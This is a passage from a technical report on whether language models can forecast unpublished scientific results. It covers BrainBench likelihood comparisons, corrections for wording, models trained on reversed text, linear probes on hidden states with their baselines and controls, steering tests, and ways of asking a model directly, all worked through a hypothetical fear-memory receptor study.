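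In a real abstract, unlike in the one-word example, changing a word also changes the probability of the tokens after it, even when those tokens are the same in both versions. A closing sentence such as "R is therefore a promising target for treating phobias" is more probable after "reduced freezing" than after "increased freezing". The gap between the two versions therefore depends on every token from the first altered word to the end of the text, including any conclusion.

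### What BrainBench found

The main test set consists of 200 abstracts that neuroscientists altered, for example by reversing the direction of an effect or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Luo and colleagues tested 15 models from four families (Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), with about 7 billion to 180 billion weights. The models chose the original abstract 81.4% of the time on average, and every model did better than the human experts, whose accuracy was 63.4%.

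The 171 experts had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience. Their accuracy rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for each test case. The researchers excluded anyone who admitted using outside resources, so the experts were working from memory. Scientists who could search the literature might have done better.

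The models' lead was 18 percentage points on the abstracts altered by people, but about 10 on another 100 altered by GPT-4, so 18 points is not a general estimate of how much better the models are at predicting neuroscience.

Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones. Among smaller models, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 70.5%, and Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion, scored 82.5%. Luo and colleagues attribute Phi-3's score to carefully selected training data. But Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, after all the BrainBench abstracts had appeared, so leakage is harder to rule out for it than for the older models.

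Base models scored about three points higher than versions of the same models tuned for chat or instructions. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders scientific inference. But the extra training may only make this method less accurate, by disturbing the probabilities the model assigns to a journal abstract while leaving the underlying information intact elsewhere in the model.

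The researchers also trained Mistral-7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published from 2002 to 2022, and called the result BrainGPT. Accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, a difference of six abstracts out of 200. The standard error of an accuracy near 83% on that many cases is about 2.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The reported significance test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after tuning. It shows that neuroscience text became more predictable for the model, but not necessarily that the model got better at picking the right result.

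The models tended to do well or badly on the same abstracts. The rank correlation between the gaps of two models averaged 0.75, while the correlation between a model's gaps and the experts' accuracy averaged 0.15. Fifteen models beating the experts is therefore much weaker evidence than fifteen independent successes would be. The 0.15 may understate how much the models and experts agree, because the experts gave only about five answers per abstract, and such a noisy measure of difficulty limits how high the correlation can be. If people and models do make different mistakes, they can correct each other.

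### How much of the score is a forecast

A model could choose the right abstract without predicting the result from the methods. The result might have been in its training data, or the right abstract might read more naturally than the other. Luo and colleagues ran several controls for these possibilities.

They first gave the models only the sentences that contained an altered result. Accuracy fell sharply, so the result sentences alone could not account for the score. They then swapped sentences between abstracts from the same subfield, so that the models still saw neuroscience text but not a coherent account of one study. Accuracy also fell, but by less than it did without context. Some of the benefit of context therefore comes from the general subject and some from the particular study.

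Luo and colleagues conclude that the models integrate information from across the abstract, including the background and methods. The controls support the claim about integration better than the claim about the background and methods. Removing the context of a result sentence removes the conclusion as well as the methods, and a model could identify the original result from a conclusion that fits only that result.

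A further analysis of Mistral-7B helps separate the two. The researchers tracked the perplexity difference token by token, starting at the first altered word. I have combined their categories below.

| | Original ahead at the first altered word | Altered version ahead at the first altered word |
|---|---|---|
| Original ahead at the end of the abstract | 63% | 20% |
| Altered version ahead at the end | 8% | 9% |

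At the first altered word, the original version had the higher likelihood in 71% of cases, and by the end of the abstract this rose to 83%. The 71% is closer to a forecast, because the model has processed only the text before the altered result. It still exceeds the experts' 63.4%, even though they could see the whole abstract. The 12-point increase might come from later results that each add some evidence, or from conclusions that match only the original.

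Luo and colleagues tested for memorisation by dividing a text's compressed size under zlib, a standard compression program, by its perplexity. If a text compresses poorly but has a low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in the training data, showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But scientific articles known to be in the training data of some models didn't show it either. The measure detects text that appears many times in the training data, but it may miss an abstract that appears only once.

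The dates are better evidence that the models had not seen the abstracts in training. The training data ended in July 2022 for Galactica, September 2022 for Llama 2 and December 2022 for Falcon, all before the abstracts appeared in 2023. Mistral's cutoff is unknown, and its developers released it in September 2023. Preprints could still have revealed some results early, but then abstracts published near the start of 2023 should have been easier for the models. For the largest Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon models, Luo and colleagues found correlations between publication date and difficulty of at most 0.033 in either direction.

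The cleanest control was to train new models on a known collection of text. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained GPT-2, a small, old design with 124 million weights, on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers used to train BrainGPT. That is about 0.065% of the amount of text used to train Llama 2. GPT-2 scored 63% on BrainBench, level with the experts, and a version with 774 million weights scored 72%.

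How the program split words into tokens mattered a great deal. GPT-2 did worse when trained on neuroscience with its standard tokenizer, which breaks up many names of brain regions and neurotransmitters. The 63% score came from using a tokenizer built on neuroscience text, in which about a quarter of the tokens were related to the field, compared with 12% in the standard tokenizer. An ordinary GPT-2, trained on web pages and then tuned on the neuroscience papers, scored about the same, 63.5%.

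Leakage can't easily explain the 72% result, because the training papers ended in 2022. The large models scored 81.4%, and the difference could reflect their size, their broader training or some leakage. Luo, Sun and Love suggest that statistical patterns in the literature may be enough for expert-level performance, without the reasoning abilities that people associate with larger models. That seems right for this task, but it only requires choosing between two results that someone else has written.

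### What else moves the gap

The difference in the likelihoods a model assigns to two abstracts depends on both the outcomes they report and their wording. Replacing "reduced" with the rarer word "attenuated" lowers the probability of the text without changing the result. If a researcher describes one outcome in common words and the other in rare ones, the wording biases the comparison toward the first.

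Length affects log-likelihood and perplexity differently. Every extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so a comparison of totals favours short texts. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens, but sometimes it overcorrects. Suppose an abstract reporting reduced freezing has 250 tokens and a log-likelihood of −575, while one reporting no difference has 254 tokens and −580. The first text is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the second. But the second has the lower perplexity, at exp(580/254) = 9.81 against exp(575/250) = 9.97, because its four extra tokens add only 1.25 nats each, less than the first text's average of 2.3. BrainBench largely avoids this problem because its alterations are small, but it would matter to anyone who added "no difference" as a third option for R.

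The base rate of each outcome matters too, because a model trained mostly on reports of weakened memory may give "reduced" a higher likelihood for any receptor. One check is to replace R with the names of other receptors, or with an invented name. If the gap hardly changes, the prediction reflects what such papers usually report and has little to do with R.

Base rates can account for a large share of a score. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 58.5% with the passage and question. It scored 62.2% without either, comparing only the general probabilities of "yes" and "no".

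Altering an abstract can also leave traces, some of which Luo and colleagues list in their instructions for GPT-4. An editor may change "decreases" to "increases" but leave a later reference to "this decrease", or change "a decline" to "a enhancement". The instructions also list mistakes that GPT-4 had made in earlier attempts, such as edits that contradicted the conclusion or one another. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked the test cases, which should have removed the obvious errors. But an altered abstract can be free of contradictions and still read slightly less naturally than one written as a whole, and likelihood is very sensitive to such differences.

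One remedy would be to rewrite both versions so that neither is the authors' own text. Another would be to cut both abstracts right after the first altered result, which would remove any clues in the conclusion.

### Several phrasings of one outcome

A model distributes probability over exact strings of words, so an outcome's probability can be split among several strings that describe it. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but much of the probability for bathing goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list.

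Comparing single words can reverse a scientific prediction when the model spreads an outcome's probability over several synonyms. Suppose that, after the description of the R study, the model gives "decreased" a probability of 0.10 and "increased" 0.08. Comparing only these two words favours less freezing. But suppose the model also gives "reduced" 0.02, "enhanced" 0.05 and "elevated" 0.03. Adding the synonyms gives 0.12 for less freezing and 0.16 for more, so the model's probabilities favour more freezing.

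Adding up synonyms works when the outcome is a single word. It is impractical for whole abstracts, since nobody can list every way to report a result. Holtzman and colleagues instead subtract the log-likelihood that the outcome would have without the study's particular context:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | d)

Here y is the wording of the outcome, x is the description of the study, and d is a short generic lead-in, such as "compared with controls, freezing". The lead-in keeps the model predicting the right kind of text. The researchers found that probabilities without a lead-in varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not built to score isolated fragments.

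The correction works because the probability of a word is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the probability of choosing that word to express it. In the example, "decreased" takes five sixths of the probability for less freezing, and "increased" takes half of the probability for more. If these shares are the same after the generic lead-in, they cancel in the subtraction. Suppose each outcome has a total probability of 0.12 after the lead-in:

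| Outcome | Listed word, given the study | Listed word, after the lead-in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less freezing | "decreased", 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| More freezing | "increased", 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.33 |

The score is the logarithm of the ratio, so the correction favours more freezing, in agreement with the summed synonyms.

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 at several sizes. Depending on the model, the correction gave the best or joint best result on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. Its effect varied greatly from one set to another, as these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 show:

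| Question set | Raw likelihood | Average per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Choosing the outcome with the highest average log probability per token is the same as choosing the one with the lowest perplexity. This method did far better than the correction on HellaSwag, where a computer program wrote the wrong endings. Many of those endings were on topic but odd in themselves, and the correction cancels out that oddness. BrainBench also pairs a natural text with an altered one, and its published scores use uncorrected perplexity. Applying the correction to the altered results would test how much the scores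 depend on traces of editing.

Raw likelihood did best on ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the correct answers were stock phrases, so a phrase's general probability helped identify the correct answer, and the correction removed that information.

The correction causes a similar problem in forecasting, because it removes the base rate of the outcome along with the effect of wording. Suppose the model gives less freezing a total probability of 0.10 and more freezing 0.20 after the generic lead-in, and that the study's description changes these to 0.12 and 0.16. The corrected score would favour less freezing, even though the model still gives more freezing the higher probability.

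The corrected score measures how much more likely than usual each outcome becomes given the description of this study. That is reasonable in an exam where the options have no useful base rates. A researcher predicting what the next paper will report should keep the base rate, because it is informative. For predicting what is true, removing the base rate might help if it mainly reflects publication bias, but this would also remove any real tendency of such drugs to weaken memory. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected scores would show whether a prediction depends on the correction.

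Holtzman and colleagues also reversed the comparison, scoring the same text after each possible answer. Given "the bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although the two are equally good explanations. When the explanation came first, "the bar closed" scored about −12 after either one. For R, a researcher could state each possible outcome first and compare the likelihood of the same description of the methods after each. Probability would no longer be divided among the wordings of the outcomes, but this score also leaves out the base rate.

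### Models trained on reversed text

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models on 20 years of neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. These models process the conclusion first, then the results, and the methods and background last. At all three sizes tested, they did about as well as models trained on normal text, and the largest reversed model surpassed the human experts. This suggests that the likelihood gap doesn't measure reasoning from methods to results, because reversing the text should then have hurt performance.

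Probability theory explains why this is possible. Write M for the methods, O for the outcome and C for the conclusion. The probability of the whole abstract can be factored from either end:

p(M) p(O | M) p(C | M, O) = p(C) p(O | C) p(M | O, C)

Both sides equal p(M, O, C), the joint probability of the methods, outcome and conclusion. A forward model computes the probability of the outcome given the methods. A backward model instead computes the probability of the methods given the outcome and conclusion, which carries the same information about how well the three fit together.

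Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that a model with consistent probabilities should have the same perplexity on a text whether it works forwards, backwards or in any fixed scrambled order. Each conditional probability is the ratio of two joint probabilities, one including the new token and one without it. When the logarithms are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the log probability of the whole text, which does not depend on the order.

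They also found two errors in the earlier study of reversed text. The models had no marker for the start of a text, so the forward calculation left out the probability of the first token and the backward calculation left out that of the last. The earlier researchers had also built a separate tokenizer for the reversed text, and it split the text into different pieces. The two perplexities were therefore not measured on the same sequence.

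To correct this, they trained 27 new GPT-2 models, one for each combination of three sizes, three text orders (forward, backward and scrambled) and three random starting points. All used the same tokenizer and neuroscience papers. Across 9,413 test passages, the perplexities of the forward and backward models had a correlation of 0.995, but the forward models had slightly lower perplexity, and the difference grew with model size. The models trained on scrambled text had much higher perplexities. The researchers traced these differences to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. It gave more weight to tokens either very near or very far away.

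On BrainBench, the corrected forward and backward models again performed similarly. The 2024 study had reported that backward models matched human experts less closely on which abstracts were difficult, but the corrected backward models matched them about as closely as the forward models did, with average correlations of 0.10 and 0.12. The scrambled models could not be tested because some abstracts did not fill the fixed-length window that the scrambling required.

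For a forward model, the gap can fairly be called an expectation in the sense that it equals the log odds the model gives to one set of results and conclusions over the other, given the methods. This is because the two versions of an abstract share the same background and methods, whose probability cancels in the comparison. But the score measures how well the parts of the abstract fit together, and backward models succeed too, so a good score is no evidence that a model works from the methods towards a result, as a scientist would when making a forecast.

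The inconsistency between orders also limits how much a small gap can show. The correlation of 0.995 compares whole passages that differ widely in difficulty, while BrainBench depends on much smaller differences between two nearly identical texts. On those differences, the correlation between the retrained models averaged 0.74. Two models trained on the same papers can therefore match closely on which abstracts are predictable and still differ on which result is more probable.

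A researcher who wants to use the gap for R should check that its sign stays the same after reasonable changes, such as a different synonym, a different lead-in or another training run. If the model favors an outcome worded with "reduced" but not the same outcome worded with "attenuated", the comparison has measured the wording. Luo, Xu and colleagues suggest that disagreement between training orders could indicate that a model's probabilities are unreliable, though they have not yet tested whether it identifies wrong predictions.

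The BrainBench evidence is also narrow, because Luo and Love took part in all four studies, which reuse the same 200 abstracts from one journal. The abstracts date from 2023, so models with later cutoffs may have been trained on them. Testing a current model would require new abstracts and access to its token probabilities. If an independent group did this in another field, with both versions of each abstract rewritten and the conclusions removed, it would be a much stronger test of whether likelihoods can forecast results.

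## Training linear probes on hidden states

The likelihood gap for R depends partly on the wording of the two outcomes. A linear probe avoids this problem because its input is a description of the study without any outcome. But training the probe requires labels, which have to come from similar studies with known results because an unresolved finding has no label of its own.

### From past studies to a prediction about R

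Suppose a researcher has 400 published studies in which a drug blocked a receptor after mice recalled a fear memory. The researcher removes the results and conclusions from each abstract and labels the study 1 if the drug weakened the memory and 0 if it did not.

For each shortened abstract, the researcher saves one hidden state from the model and has to choose which layer and token to take it from. The last token is a common choice because a language model computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so only the last can draw on the whole text. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used hidden states from the prompt to predict which option Llama 3.1-8B would pick in a multiple-choice question after writing an explanation. Probes on tokens early in the question did little better than guessing, and performance improved sharply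 at the final tokens. Early layers also did poorly, and whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the dataset. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used probes to predict whether five open models' answers were correct and got the best calibration from the middle layers, typically 16 to 24.

The probe itself is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

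Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise this quantity over the training studies:

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ |w|²

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Probes need it because they have one weight for each number in the hidden state, and a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. With that many weights and only 400 studies, some choice of w will almost always separate the training labels perfectly, even if the labels were random. A perfect score on the training studies therefore doesn't show that the probe will work on new ones, so the researcher chooses λ and the layer on one set of held-out studies and reports the score on another.

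As a toy example, suppose the description of the R study gives just three numbers, h = (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), and training gave w = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and b = 0.04. The weighted sum is 0.96 − 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.90, and σ(0.90) is about 0.71, so the probe gives a probability of about 71% that blocking R weakens the memory.

A probe could also return 0.71 without using the hidden state. If 71% of the training studies reported weakening, a probe with all weights at zero and b = 0.90 would return 0.71 for every receptor. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tests whether hidden states predict events in a story before they begin. For this reason, it compares its probes with a constant score equal to the share of positive cases in training.

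The same work keeps all samples from a story on one side of the train/test split, because otherwise a probe can score well by recognising the story. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports making this mistake in an earlier paper, where a random split put examples from the same source item in both the training and test sets and inflated the results. In the fear memory example, all experiments from one paper, and preferably all studies of one receptor, should be on the same side of the split.

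### Labels come from resolved findings

The R study has no label, so the researcher has to train the probe on resolved findings and assume that what it learns applies to new ones.

Suppose the model's training data ended in December 2023. Most of the 400 studies appeared before then, so the model may have been trained on their full abstracts, results included. A probe trained on these studies might learn to retrieve memorised results. The model has no memorised result for R, so the probe could fail on R even after scoring well on held-out studies from the same years.

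A safer plan is to train the probe on studies from 2024, choose the layer and λ on studies from 2025, and test on studies from 2026. None of these results would be in the model's training data, provided that no preprint revealed them earlier. However, this plan limits the number of labels. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough, but a narrow field may not produce that many relevant studies in a year. A small test set is also a problem. With 25 positive and 25 negative studies, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power would have a standard error of about 0.08, so a score of 0.65 could be luck. The researcher could include other kinds of drug studies, but then the labels would be less relevant to R. An older model would have more literature after its cutoff, but it would probably have learned less about the subject.

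Splitting the labels by date does not rule out memorised results if the model's own training text runs past the split date. *Uncertainty Quantification on Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction* (2024) splits its data so that every training trial ended before a chosen date and every test trial started after it. For Phase I trials the date was 13 August 2014. This split keeps the test results out of the training data of a classifier trained from scratch, but a language model from 2024 probed with the same split may already have memorised them.

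One way to check whether a model is remembering results is to compare its scores before and after its training cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) does this for models prompted to rank drug targets. AUROC changed by only −0.007 after the cutoff (95% interval −0.035 to +0.021). It should have dropped if the models had relied on remembering the trials. Sponsors may have announced some of the later trials before the cutoff, which could have hidden a drop, but leaving out the first year after each cutoff, when this was most likely, did not reveal one. Researchers could run the same test on a probe trained on old studies of fear memory.

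Some probes are trained without labels to find a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Finding such a direction does not show that it would extend to results that nobody knows yet.

### What a probe may learn instead

Even with clean labels, a probe will use anything in the hidden state that helps predict them, possibly including when the model learned the information. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages, each on a different dataset. A linear probe could distinguish entities in the earliest stage from those in the latest with over 90% accuracy, even for entities the probe had not been trained on.

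If results had changed over time, a probe could score well on past studies by detecting their age. Suppose early studies of receptor blockers mostly reported weaker memory, while later and larger ones mostly did not. A probe that relied on age would give every new study a low probability of reporting weaker memory, whatever the receptor. Mixing studies from before and after the model's training cutoff would carry a similar risk, because the hidden states might separate studies the model was trained on from new ones.

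A probe may also pick up on publishing practices. Registered reports are more likely than other papers to include null results, and their abstracts may mention the registration. A probe that learned this wording would get better at predicting the publication target without learning anything about receptors. Removing the wording would help, but mentions of large samples and careful methods might still indicate that a paper is a registered report.

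The topic is harder to deal with. If drugs that block one family of receptors weaken memory in nearly every published study, a probe can do well by recognising the family. This is useful if R belongs to that family, but otherwise the probe may have learned nothing relevant to R, and a high average score would hide the problem.

### Can the words alone do as well?

The simplest control is to train a classifier on the same descriptions and labels without using the model. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) includes a logistic regression to test whether a simple method can predict trial success without a large language model. If a word-based classifier matches the probe, there is little reason to credit the model's hidden states for the probe's accuracy.

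Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) applied this control and several stricter ones in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote families of four physics problems that differed only in a detail with no effect on the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They counted a family as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats, which happened in 70 of 140 families. They then trained probes to predict from the prompts alone which families were sensitive, holding out one family at a time for testing.

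The best probe, at layer 18 of 28, had an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.651, which suggests that the model's processing made useful information available. But a classifier that used the spread of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.727. The 95% interval for the probe's lead over that classifier runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the hidden states may have added nothing to what the token probabilities already provided.

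The AUROC of 0.760 is probably also slightly inflated, because it is the best of 28 scores on the same data. For a test of this size, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of 28 independent useless probes would score about 0.60 on average instead of 0.50. The actual inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but the reported interval does not account for this inflation.

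Word frequencies are also a weak baseline because they ignore word order. Kirin used stronger text-based baselines in a study of Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Ouro answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within those tokens. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for Ouro's token probabilities and 0.641 for word frequencies. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text, scored 0.770.

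The text score depended heavily on which model read the text. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 0.552 on the same text. When Kirin based the labels on the first final answer Ouro gave instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose to 0.777. Comparing the probe with one text classifier is therefore not enough to show whether the hidden states contain information that the text doesn't.

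The probe looked less impressive on a second set of 1,164 harder questions. The hidden states scored 0.683, while a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, scored 0.681. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the interval for the gain over the baseline just included zero. Much of what the probe detected could therefore have been how difficult the questions were.

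Kirin controlled for question difficulty by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had learned more than which questions were hard. But a word-frequency classifier scored 75%, so the text also contained the relevant information. The wrong answer came earlier in most pairs, and the probe did well mainly on those. The probe may have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon.

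For the receptor study, a fair baseline would be a text classifier fine-tuned on the same abstracts, along with simple facts such as the drug class, the year and the number of mice. If the classifier did as well as the probe, the prediction about R might still be good, but the researcher would have no evidence that the prediction came from the model's hidden states.

### Untrained models and shuffled labels

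In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as disk usage. They asked whether a property is easier to recover from the hidden states than from the input, whether recovering it depends on the model's trained weights and their order, and whether changing the probed signal changes the forecast.

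For the first question, they trained other models directly on the input. For the second, they replaced Toto's weights with random ones, or ran its trained layers in the wrong order. An untrained network is a useful control because it still turns the input into long vectors, from which a linear probe can recover some properties.

The table shows their main results as macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall (the share of cases found) for each category, then averages the results over all categories. A perfect score is 1.

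| Property | Toto's hidden states | Best model on the raw input | Toto with random weights | Toto with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system takes a measurement | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Part of the system it comes from | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of measurements recorded together | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

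The top row is the best evidence that training made a property easier to read. In the third row, the probe does much better with trained weights than with random ones, but a model trained on the raw input does just as well. A researcher who used only the untrained copy as a control would have missed this. In the last row, the probe scores poorly even though other models recovered the information almost perfectly from the input. The information may be absent from the hidden states or stored in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

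The final column gives the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels, which show how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn. These scores can be above chance. When Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, those with shuffled labels were right 33% to 42% of the time, while random choice would have been right 28% of the time. Kirin has not found the reason. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of scores to compare with the score from the real labels.

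Shuffling the labels of individual studies can fail to reveal that a probe has memorised receptors. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, detect this better. Each word in a control task has the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity.

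The researcher could do the same by giving each receptor a random label and using it for every study of that receptor. Suppose a probe correctly labels 74% of held-out studies when trained on the real labels and 70% when trained on the random ones. Its selectivity is only four percentage points, so it could have got most of its accuracy by recognising receptors. Holding out every study of the test receptors would prevent this, because the probe would have no memorised labels for them.

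### Holding out fields and years

A probe for R has to work beyond the studies that trained it, so the test should leave out whole fields as well as individual papers. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on some areas of physics and tested it on another. The AUROC was 0.750, almost as high as before. But shuffled labels produced a score at least that good about 37% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the probe works in a new area. The main test was easier than it looked because 71% of the held-out families used a template similar to one in the training data.

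Their test on new problems shows how recognising the topic can raise a probe's AUROC. On 15 families written after training, the probe's AUROC was 0.820. The families contained two kinds of irrelevant detail, and the probe tended to score one kind high and the other low. Within each kind, the AUROC was only 0.667 and 0.688, and neither figure is reliable with so few families. A probe trained on several classes of drug should likewise be scored within each class, because telling the classes apart may raise its overall AUROC.

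Holding out years tests whether the relationship the probe learned lasts. A researcher could train on one year and test on the next, then move both forward and repeat. If accuracy falls as the gap between training and testing grows, the probe has probably learned something temporary, such as a fashion in methods. Testing on papers from several years would make this easier to see, but only an older model would have that much literature after its cutoff.

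### Probes for events that have not happened

No study on the preprint server arXiv seems to have trained a probe on a language model's hidden states and tested it on scientific results published after the model's training cutoff. One may exist in the biomedical literature, which has fewer papers on probing. The closest evidence comes from forecasts about the news.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with extra training in forecasting. The model answered questions such as where a court would hold a hearing in June 2025, usually with news articles in the prompt. Another language model compared each answer with the actual outcome, and the researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer would be right. They tried all 36 layers, seven points from the start of the reasoning to its end, and three ways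 of combining the hidden states of many tokens.

On 302 test questions with ten answers each, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.756, no better than the model's stated confidence. The probe was fairly well calibrated, with probabilities that differed from the actual accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average. Probes that used only the prompt's hidden states, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

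Part of that score may come from the articles. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and roughly 30% of the time otherwise. Since it was right about 37% of the time overall, an article must have mentioned the answer for roughly one question in nine. Predicting whether the model was right from these mentions alone would give an AUROC of about 0.63, so they could explain some of the probe's success but probably not all of it. For R, a forecast would be pointless if an article already contained the answer.

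The labels in this study also differ from those a scientist would want, because they train the probe to predict whether the model's forecast will be right rather than what will happen. With only two possible outcomes, the probe's score can be converted into a probability for each. If the model predicts that blocking R weakens memory, and the probe gives that forecast a 30% chance of being right, the other outcome gets 70%. With many possible outcomes, a low score is only a reason to distrust the forecast.

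A probe's ability to predict errors depends on what the model knows. Ashok and May found that their probes could not predict when a model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and they attribute this to the prediction requiring knowledge that the model lacks. Sarfati and colleagues had more success, perhaps because a model forecasting with little evidence in its prompt is easier to recognise than one that has learned something false. A model trained on a biased literature might produce the same hidden states for a false expectation about R as for a true one.

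Work on clinical trials is closer to the subject of this report, though its methods are less like probing. *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results in clinical trials from their prospective registrations* (2025) trains small classifiers on embeddings from models such as bioBERT to predict a trial's side effects from its registration. The classifiers include neural networks and a method that compares each trial with its 60 nearest neighbours. This is forecasting only if the embedding models' training text ended before the trials reported their results.

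Together, these studies make it reasonable to try a probe on unresolved scientific findings, but they do not indicate how accurate it would be. Although the news study shows that hidden states can help identify forecasts that will fail, a direction learned from old experiments may still not predict the result of a new one.

### Changing the probed direction

A high probe score shows that information is recoverable, but the model may not use it. To test this, a researcher can change the hidden state and see whether the model's own prediction changes. For R, this could mean adding a step of length α in the direction of the probe's weights:

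h′ = h + α w / |w|

The rest of the model then runs on h′. If the model's probability for "reduced" freezing rises relative to "increased", and random steps of the same length have no such effect, the direction influences the prediction. A higher probe score is not evidence of this influence, because the change to h′ always raises the probe's weighted sum by α|w|.

Mavani and colleagues ran a similar test on Toto, using a probe they had trained to predict sudden bursts in future measurements. They blended Toto's hidden states for a quiet series with those for a series that was about to have a burst, then repeated this with a randomly chosen series for comparison. The probe's score rose as intended, but on average fewer than half of the forecasts had larger bursts than the comparison forecasts. The probe had found information about bursts, but the test gave no sign that changing this information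 changed the forecast in the expected way.

Mishra and colleagues found that adding the probe's direction to Qwen's hidden states on problems where it had been stable made it more sensitive to irrelevant details, but only 37% of these problems crossed the sensitivity threshold, even at twice the probe's own scale. Switching off four attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism, had a much larger effect. In 20 strongly sensitive families, it removed nearly all of the drop in confidence, while random changes of the same size removed about 2%. The sensitivity therefore seems to depend on more of the model's activity than the probe detected. The same procedure had no reliable effect in two other models.

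Kirin tried to improve Ouro's answers by shifting its hidden states along directions taken from probes, and none of the attempts worked. Other directions or larger changes could still work, but these results show that a probe can predict success even when shifting hidden states along its direction does not cause it.

Researchers would need evidence that the direction a probe finds affects the model's predictions before calling the probe's output the model's own expectation about R. A direction that doesn't affect the model's predictions could still help researchers choose experiments, as long as the probe's predictions hold up on studies published later.

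## Asking the model directly

Direct generation takes the model's written answer as the prediction, without examining the model's internals. That answer depends partly on the form of the question.

### Five forms of the question

The first form is multiple choice. The researcher describes the R study and asks the model whether the treated mice will freeze less than, more than, or about as much as the saline mice. The researcher then asks again with the options in a different order, to guard against the order effect.

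The second form asks for a probability, such as the chance that the blocker reduces freezing. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities that the likelihood channel uses. For example, the model could write "70%" and still give "increased" a higher probability than "reduced" in an abstract.

In the third form, the researcher asks the model for a number. If the saline mice freeze for 60% of the session, the model might predict 45% for the treated mice, which gives both the direction and the size of the expected effect.

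In the fourth form, the model writes the expected result in its own words. It might predict that freezing falls, that the effect lasts for weeks, and that the drug does nothing unless the mice have first recalled the memory. Someone then has to grade each claim.

The fifth form repeats one of the others many times. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the model answers 14 times out of 20 that blocking R weakens the memory, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

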